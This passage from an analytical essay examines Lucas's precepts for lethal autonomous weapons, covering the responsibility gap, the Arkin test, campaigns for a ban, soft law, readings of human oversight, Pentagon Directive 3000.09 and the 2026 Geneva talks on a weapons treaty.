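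Sparrow's bombing doesn't obviously belong in either category, since he stipulates that nothing malfunctioned. Lucas could answer that a robot built to obey the law has malfunctioned if it bombs surrendering soldiers, whatever reasons its software computed. If its makers took due care, nobody would be guilty. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are nobody's fault, and objects only to weapons for which this is typical. But careful testing prevents deaths that negligence would have caused, so although fewer people are wrongly killed, a larger share of those deaths are nobody's fault. Lucas has the better argument if what matters is the number of people wrongly killed, but he has not answered Sparrow if each of them is owed someone to blame.

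Compensation is also harder to get than Precept 8 suggests. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), which argues for a ban, examines the obstacles in American law. Victims generally cannot sue the US government over policy decisions, combat or events abroad. Contractors are also immune from claims over combat, and from claims over weapons built to precise specifications that the government approved, as long as the contractors did not conceal a known danger. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, immunity protected both the government and the manufacturer of the air-defence weapon. Even without immunity, victims would have to prove that the weapon was defective, and a civilian death alone does not prove this because the law of war tolerates some civilian deaths.

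Precept 11 could even strengthen the contractors' defence. It instructs procurement officials to write the benchmarks into their contracts, which would give a manufacturer the sort of approved specification that protects it from lawsuits.

These immunities also apply to crewed weapons, and one of them defeated a lawsuit over a helicopter crash. They are therefore a poor reason to prefer crewed weapons, but Precept 8 would need new legislation to overcome them. One option is a no-fault scheme, like those for vaccine injuries, which pays victims without proof of a defect. Human Rights Watch rightly objects that paying victims is not the same as holding someone accountable, but if everyone took due care, there may be no wrongdoer to hold accountable.

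Precept 9 also goes further than the law Lucas relies on. According to Human Rights Watch, international criminal law makes a person directly responsible for a robot's unlawful killings only if they deployed it intending to commit a crime. An engineer who carelessly skipped a test would not meet that standard, so prosecution would depend on domestic courts.

The more serious omission concerns the people who use the robots. Precepts 8 and 9 cover research, design and manufacturing. Suppose an officer attends the seminar, signs the form, and then sends a robot that passed its tests in the open ocean into a crowded harbour. The manufacturer did nothing wrong, and the officer has complied with Precept 11. Under Precept 6 the officer remains accountable, but the precept sets no standard of fault or penalty. The usual doctrine for commanders doesn't fill the gap. As Human Rights Watch explains,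 it requires that a subordinate committed a crime and that the commander knew or had reason to know of it. A robot cannot commit a crime, and it is unclear whether one robot's error would put a commander on notice about every robot of the same model, though it should if they run the same software.

Other philosophers have tried to place responsibility with the users. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, places it in the military chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever a robot does. The senior specialist who approves a robot submarine's orders at the Naval Postgraduate School has a similar role, but is responsible only for errors in the orders. A volunteer cannot complain of being surprised, and someone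 who must sign has a strong reason to demand good tests first. But agreeing to take the blame for an unforeseeable killing does not make a person guilty of it, and the victim's family might not be satisfied with a volunteer.

### Is it enough to make no more mistakes than people?

Sparrow and Lucas raise a different objection in their 2016 article on naval war. People often fail to behave ethically, but where the duty is to avoid killing needlessly, "morality demands perfection". It may therefore be wrong to justify a weapon solely by showing that it makes no more mistakes than the alternative. They leave the question open and say they may well disagree about it.

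In the invented example, people attack unlawful targets 2% of the time. Each of those attacks is a failure, and nobody tells a soldier that one in fifty is acceptable. The Arkin test makes this failure rate the standard for a robot to meet. The natural reply is that a military has to choose between imperfect options. In 10,000 such situations, people would carry out 200 unlawful attacks and a robot with half their error rate would carry out 100, so refusing the robot for being imperfect would mean 100 more unlawful attacks.

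This reply is convincing if people and robots are the only options, but often they are not. A robot that checks with a person before it attacks may do better than either alone. Sparrow and Lucas note that such a check might be a reasonable further precaution even if robots identified targets as reliably as people do. Precept 4 already supports this, because it requires the best available means, not just one that matches human performance. The objection therefore succeeds against Precept 5 alone but is weaker against the two precepts together. An average also doesn't show who is killed. The robot's 100 victims might include people any soldier would have spared, such as a child with a toy gun.

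The test also seems to conflict with Lucas's claim that nobody needs robots to be "more ethical or more humane than human agents". If a robot must behave at least as well as people, and militaries must use it when it behaves better, he appears to want more ethical robots. He came close to saying so at Santa Clara University where, according to the Markkula Center's *Can a machine have a conscience?*, he suggested that rule-following robots might be more moral in war than people, though he then qualified the claim.

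Lucas answers that the test measures compliance with the law, not moral judgement, and admits that calling it a test of robot "morality" is somewhat misleading. There is no contradiction, because a robot can break fewer laws than a soldier without having any morality, just as a car with a speed limiter breaks fewer speed limits than a careless driver.

But Precept 5 also makes the overly strong claim that a robot which passes the test satisfies the requirements of "international law and morality". Sparrow and Lucas themselves insist that ethics requires more than the law does. They describe an attack on a base full of enemy soldiers who pose no immediate threat, when the attacker knows that the enemy has agreed to surrender the next day. The legal rule of proportionality counts only harm to civilians, so it would not forbid the attack, but they consider the attack unethical. A robot could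 bomb the base and still pass the Arkin test, while many officers would hold back. Lucas can deal with this case because the test also covers the rules of engagement, which could forbid such an attack. The robot would then need no ethics of its own, but its commanders would have had to foresee the situation and apply their own ethical judgment in setting the rules.

### The duties of engineers and officers

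Lucas's scheme therefore relies heavily on the conscience of the people who design and command the robots. His 2013 chapter on engineering and lethal autonomy addresses the designers. *Drones in the Crosshairs* (2013), a review in The Philosophers' Magazine of the volume containing the chapter, quotes him as calling it "professionally inexcusable" for military robotics engineers to remain unaware of research into these moral questions or to take no part in it. On this view, an engineer can fail in a professional duty before any robot has harmed anyone.

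In *Law, Ethics and Emerging Military Technologies*, Lucas extends the argument to engineers and officers. He argues that the norms of their professions oblige them to avoid reckless endangerment and criminal negligence, and he examines how the professions could improve the voluntary limits in their codes of practice. This helps fill the gap that Precepts 8 and 9 leave. The officer who sent a robot into a crowded harbour, when it had passed its tests only in the open ocean, would have violated a professional duty even if no court could hear the case. Professional discipline also avoids the immunities that block lawsuits, although it does not compensate victims. It would probably work better for officers than for engineers, since a navy can relieve an officer of command, while most software engineers in the United States are unlicensed.

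## The proposed ban on autonomous weapons and Lucas's case against it

Lucas's main opponents wanted states to limit armed robots by treaty instead of leaving the matter to professional codes. The effort began with the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which Sharkey founded with the physicist Jürgen Altmann, the philosopher Peter Asaro and Sparrow. In its *Mission Statement* (2009), ICRAC asked governments to discuss a ban on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous robots, on the principle that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". It also feared that such robots would make wars easier to start.

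In October 2010 a majority at an expert workshop in Berlin endorsed a longer list, which would also limit the number, range, payload and endurance of remotely controlled armed vehicles. They would allow exceptions where automation had long been customary or was clearly needed to protect people from immediate threats.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), produced with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, was the first major report on fully autonomous weapons from a campaigning organisation. Some experts expected such weapons within 20 to 30 years. Human Rights Watch argued that they would lack the human qualities that restrain soldiers from killing civilians, and that the difficulty of holding anyone accountable would weaken the law as a deterrent.

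Wendell Wallach (2013), a Yale ethicist and one of the Berlin signatories, made a different proposal in *Terminating the Terminator*. He wanted states to class machines that pick targets and initiate force as *mala in se*, alongside rape and biological weapons. The US president would first declare by executive order that deliberate attacks by fully autonomous weapons already violated the law of war. Wallach expected NATO to follow, and an international agreement might come later. He called this less than an absolute ban because states could still discuss which robotic weapons merely carry out a human decision.

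### Killing without a human decision

Unlike most of these arguments, the argument from human dignity would not weaken if robots became very accurate and someone were held responsible for their mistakes. Suppose a sniper shoots one soldier in a trench, and a robot shoots another after matching the soldier's outline to a stored pattern. Both soldiers are lawful targets and nobody else is hurt. On this view, the second soldier is still wronged, because no person judged that this soldier in particular should die or had the chance to relent. Such a killing would therefore wrong the target even if the robot passed the Arkin test.

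In its *Statement on Ethical and Moral Concerns* (2018), Human Rights Watch connected such objections to the Martens Clause, a general provision in the law of war. The organization reads the clause as ruling out weapons that violate the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience. If governments accept this reading, the moral objection would carry legal weight.

One objection is that older weapons also kill people whom nobody has considered individually. An artillery crew does not think about each soldier in the trench it shells, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. But the crew decides to attack that trench at that moment, whereas a robot on a long patrol may choose both the target and the time. Sparrow concedes in *Robots and Respect* that the strongest version of the argument requires regarding the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is only a tool, whether its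 use is disrespectful depends largely on convention. He still thinks the argument is enough to justify a prohibition.

Lucas gave the argument little attention. In the CRUSER newsletter he listed it among the critics' needless worries and wondered whether it was theological. His claim that machines have no intentions suggests a better answer. On that view a robot decides nothing, so the people who sent it made the only decision. This answer works for a cruise missile aimed at a particular building, but less well for a robot whose senders did not know whom it would attack, because the critics object that no human made that decision.

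### Lucas's objections to a ban

In the *Precepts* essay, Lucas calls the proposals to outlaw autonomous weapons "classic examples of poor governance". He gives his reasons in one paragraph and a long footnote.

Lucas thought a ban was premature, but Wallach thought the opportunity for one would disappear once manufacturers and governments saw an advantage in these weapons. Both had a point, since a weapon is hard to define before it exists and hard to take away from those who already have it. A temporary halt would have been a compromise. According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, the UN investigator Christof Heyns called for national moratoria in 2013, and Wallach thought the Pentagon should have declared one for five years.

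Lucas also calls *Losing Humanity* poorly informed about technical details, but he does not identify any errors. Ignorance of the technology cannot explain support for a ban in general. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, cites an open letter in which more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers warned of a military AI arms race. The military lawyers Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) offer a more precise criticism in *Out of the Loop*, disputing Human Rights Watch's claim that fully autonomous weapons could not meet legal standards. They are right that the claim is too sweeping, since a robot that hunts submarines in the open ocean would encounter few civilians it could mistake for targets.

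Lucas also feared that a ban would unintentionally impede the use of autonomous machines in natural disasters and humanitarian crises. This objection is weaker, because ICRAC's proposed ban covers only armed robots. Research is a harder case, because the same software can guide a rescue robot or a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar overlap by prohibiting chemicals according to their purpose, so industry can still use many of them. The Berlin proposals went beyond autonomous weapons and would have restricted remote-controlled drones as well.

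Campaigners have found it hardest to answer the objection that a ban would be difficult to enforce. Wallach himself concedes in a later article, *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, that a lethal robot may differ from a harmless one by only a few lines of code or a switch. A government could make the change after inspectors had left. Bans on landmines and blinding lasers work without inspectors because outside organisations expose violations, but those weapons are easy to define and their use is easy to prove. The wreck of a drone might not show whether a person approved its last attack. Anderson and Waxman, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, add that weapons become automated in small steps, so there may be no obvious point at which a permitted weapon becomes a forbidden one.

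Lucas expected important states to reject a ban and lawless ones to ignore it, and he concluded that it would undermine respect for international law. That conclusion does not follow. Armies have shot prisoners in violation of the 1949 Geneva Conventions, but the Conventions still give courts and other governments grounds to condemn them. If violations by lawless states were a good reason not to have a rule, they would also be a reason not to have the law of armed conflict, which Lucas wants robots to obey. His objection is stronger against a treaty that only states without such weapons would sign.

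### Are autonomous weapons evil in themselves?

If Wallach were right, the exception in Precept 1 would apply, and no autonomous attack could be part of a lawful mission. Lucas replies in a footnote that the analogy with rape and biological weapons is not obvious. He adds that Wallach relies on the "largely discredited" objection that machines cannot be held accountable.

The second reply is puzzling, because Lucas agrees that they cannot be. Presumably he means that this does not matter as long as people can be. He also considers whether Wallach's reasons apply to "unmanned systems generally", although Wallach was writing only about machines that choose targets and initiate force. And he does not address Wallach's other reasons, that machines lack discrimination, empathy and the capacity for proportional judgement.

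Those reasons do not establish Wallach's conclusion either. Better engineering might enable a machine to distinguish combatants from civilians, but nothing could make rape an acceptable method of war. In his later article, Wallach accepts exceptions for defences against incoming missiles, probably for robots that protect refugees, and perhaps for attacks on unmanned submarines. Missiles and unmanned submarines have nobody on board, so he could say that the evil lies in a machine's decision to kill a person. But a robot that protects refugees might have to kill their attackers. A method with acceptable uses is not evil in itself, so Lucas is right to reject the label, though many uses of these weapons might still be wrong.

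### Soft law

Lucas preferred soft law, meaning agreed standards and best practices that are not binding. He took the approach from his 2011 paper with the law professor Gary Marchant and others. Under it, the people who develop and use a technology agree on the limits of acceptable conduct and write them down as best practice. Lucas offered his precepts as a first draft of such standards. They need no ratification, no single government can veto them, and engineers can revise them when the technology changes.

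Best practices are no easier to enforce than a treaty. A government that would ignore binding law has even less reason to follow them, and a few lines of code can conceal a breach of either. Soft law gains force when a powerful institution adopts it, for example when a navy writes the standards into its contracts. Lucas seems to have wanted stronger enforcement than that, since Precept 9 calls for trials at the International Criminal Court and accepts the death penalty where domestic law provides for it. Only legislation and treaties could put these measures into effect, and the United States, Russia and China do not belong to the court.

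Restraint by suppliers was tested in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's report on both the request and the refusal, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and an appeals court upheld the designation two to one, although the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional.

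### Precept 6 and human control

Precept 6 is the closest Lucas comes to his opponents, and he credits it to Asaro (whom he misnames Robert). It forbids delegating the decision to attack "solely to an unmanned system in the absence of human oversight". Oversight could mean any of three things:

- A person approves each attack.
- A person watches the robot and can stop an attack.
- A person approves the mission, and the robot chooses targets within it.

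An example from Wallach's later article shows why the difference matters. A walking robot carries explosives to a military outpost that is turned into a makeshift hospital before the robot arrives. If the only requirement was that a commander approve the mission, the robot blows up the hospital. If a supervisor is watching the robot, the supervisor may notice the change in time. If each attack needs approval, somebody has to check the target before the explosion.

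Wallach demands that a person approve each attack in real time. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch coordinated from 2013, demands "meaningful human control". By 2016 nearly all the states in the UN talks had adopted that phrase, but Wallach reports that its proposed definitions ranged from requiring an advance order to requiring that a person take part in each attack.

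Lucas probably meant something looser than Wallach did. According to Green's account of the Santa Clara talk, Lucas expected robots to seek authorisation wherever human commanders would have to, and thought they were unlikely to receive more authority than those commanders. A captain may sometimes fire without asking for authorisation, so by this standard a robot might too.

If Precept 6 required approval of each attack, it would forbid all use of autonomous weapons. Lucas and the campaigners would then disagree only about whether to put the rule in a treaty and whether to ban development as well. On either looser reading, they also disagree about which weapons a military may use. A binding treaty could also regulate autonomous weapons without banning them completely. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015) draws on the 1996 protocol that regulated landmines rather than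 the later Ottawa Treaty that banned anti-personnel mines.

Precept 6 can also conflict with the duty to use robots. Suppose trials show that a robot patrol boat makes the fewest unlawful attacks when nobody supervises it, because tired supervisors order it to fire when it would have waited. Precept 4 requires the navy to use the means that best complies with the law, which would mean removing the supervisors, but Precept 6 requires them to stay. Lucas does not say which precept prevails, though the words "may not be delegated" suggest a firm limit. If so, he accepts that human involvement matters even when it leads to more unlawful killing, a view close to the dignity argument. If Precept 4 prevails, human oversight is only a precaution until the machines improve.

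The conflict is sharpest for a robot submarine out of radio contact, because nobody can approve or stop its attacks. Only the loosest reading of Precept 6 would allow it to attack.

### What American policy allowed

Lucas believed that American policy already ruled out fully autonomous lethal weapons. He had predicted in April 2012 that it would, and according to Green, he told his Santa Clara audience in 2013 that robots could be autonomous or lethal, but not both.

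The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, was more permissive. As Lucas had predicted, it allowed semi-autonomous lethal weapons, and autonomous weapons that used only non-lethal force, with ordinary approval. But it also allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend ships and bases against sudden attack, and it let senior officials approve other autonomous weapons, including lethal ones. *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, overstates the restriction as Lucas did, describing the policy as a general prohibition for five to ten years, with loopholes.

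The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Breaking Defense reported that it had grown from 15 pages to 24, with ethical principles, a flowchart for approvals and a new working group. It kept the senior review, in which three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before the military fields it (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for "urgent military need". Wallach had warned in 2013 that war weakens such safeguards, since the Pentagon had sent new drones to Iraq and Afghanistan before fully testing them.

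The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is now changing faster. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the policy within 90 days and a review every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the "compressed" timetable in a letter, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reported that by December the Pentagon was also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command. Lucas treated the 2012 policy as a reason not to worry, but an administration can rewrite a directive, unlike a treaty, in three months.

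### The Geneva talks

Lucas's forecast that important states would reject a ban has held up better. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. In October 2026 the chair of one of its committees proposed negotiating a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted that same month for a UN resolution on the subject.

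The members met in Geneva in November. Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the two countries weakened the text over five days. Most states had supported negotiating a binding protocol. By the early hours of 21 November, Russia had rejected the word "negotiate" and had reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years, and left open whether it would be binding.

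Lucas was therefore right about the most important powers, but his claim that the proposals did not reflect most stakeholders' concerns looks wrong, at least for governments. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that most states at the conference favoured a binding agreement, while countries with the technology were reluctant. This also fits Wallach's warning about delay, though he wrote after the 2016 talks that the main military powers were already resisting a ban in private. Soft law did not succeed either, since the members did not agree on any standards, binding or otherwise.

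Lucas told his audience in 2013 that autonomous lethal robots did not yet exist. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said in Geneva that armies were deploying autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle". Her description also covers software that suggests targets to people, so we can't tell from it how often machines now attack on their own.

Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention, as some governments did for landmines. After the convention failed to ban anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, those governments negotiated the Ottawa Treaty separately, and 162 countries had joined by the time Wallach wrote his later article. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would avoid Russia's veto, but Russia and the United States could stay out, as they did with landmines. Countries that join may also leave later.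 In 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave the Ottawa Treaty because they feared a Russian attack.
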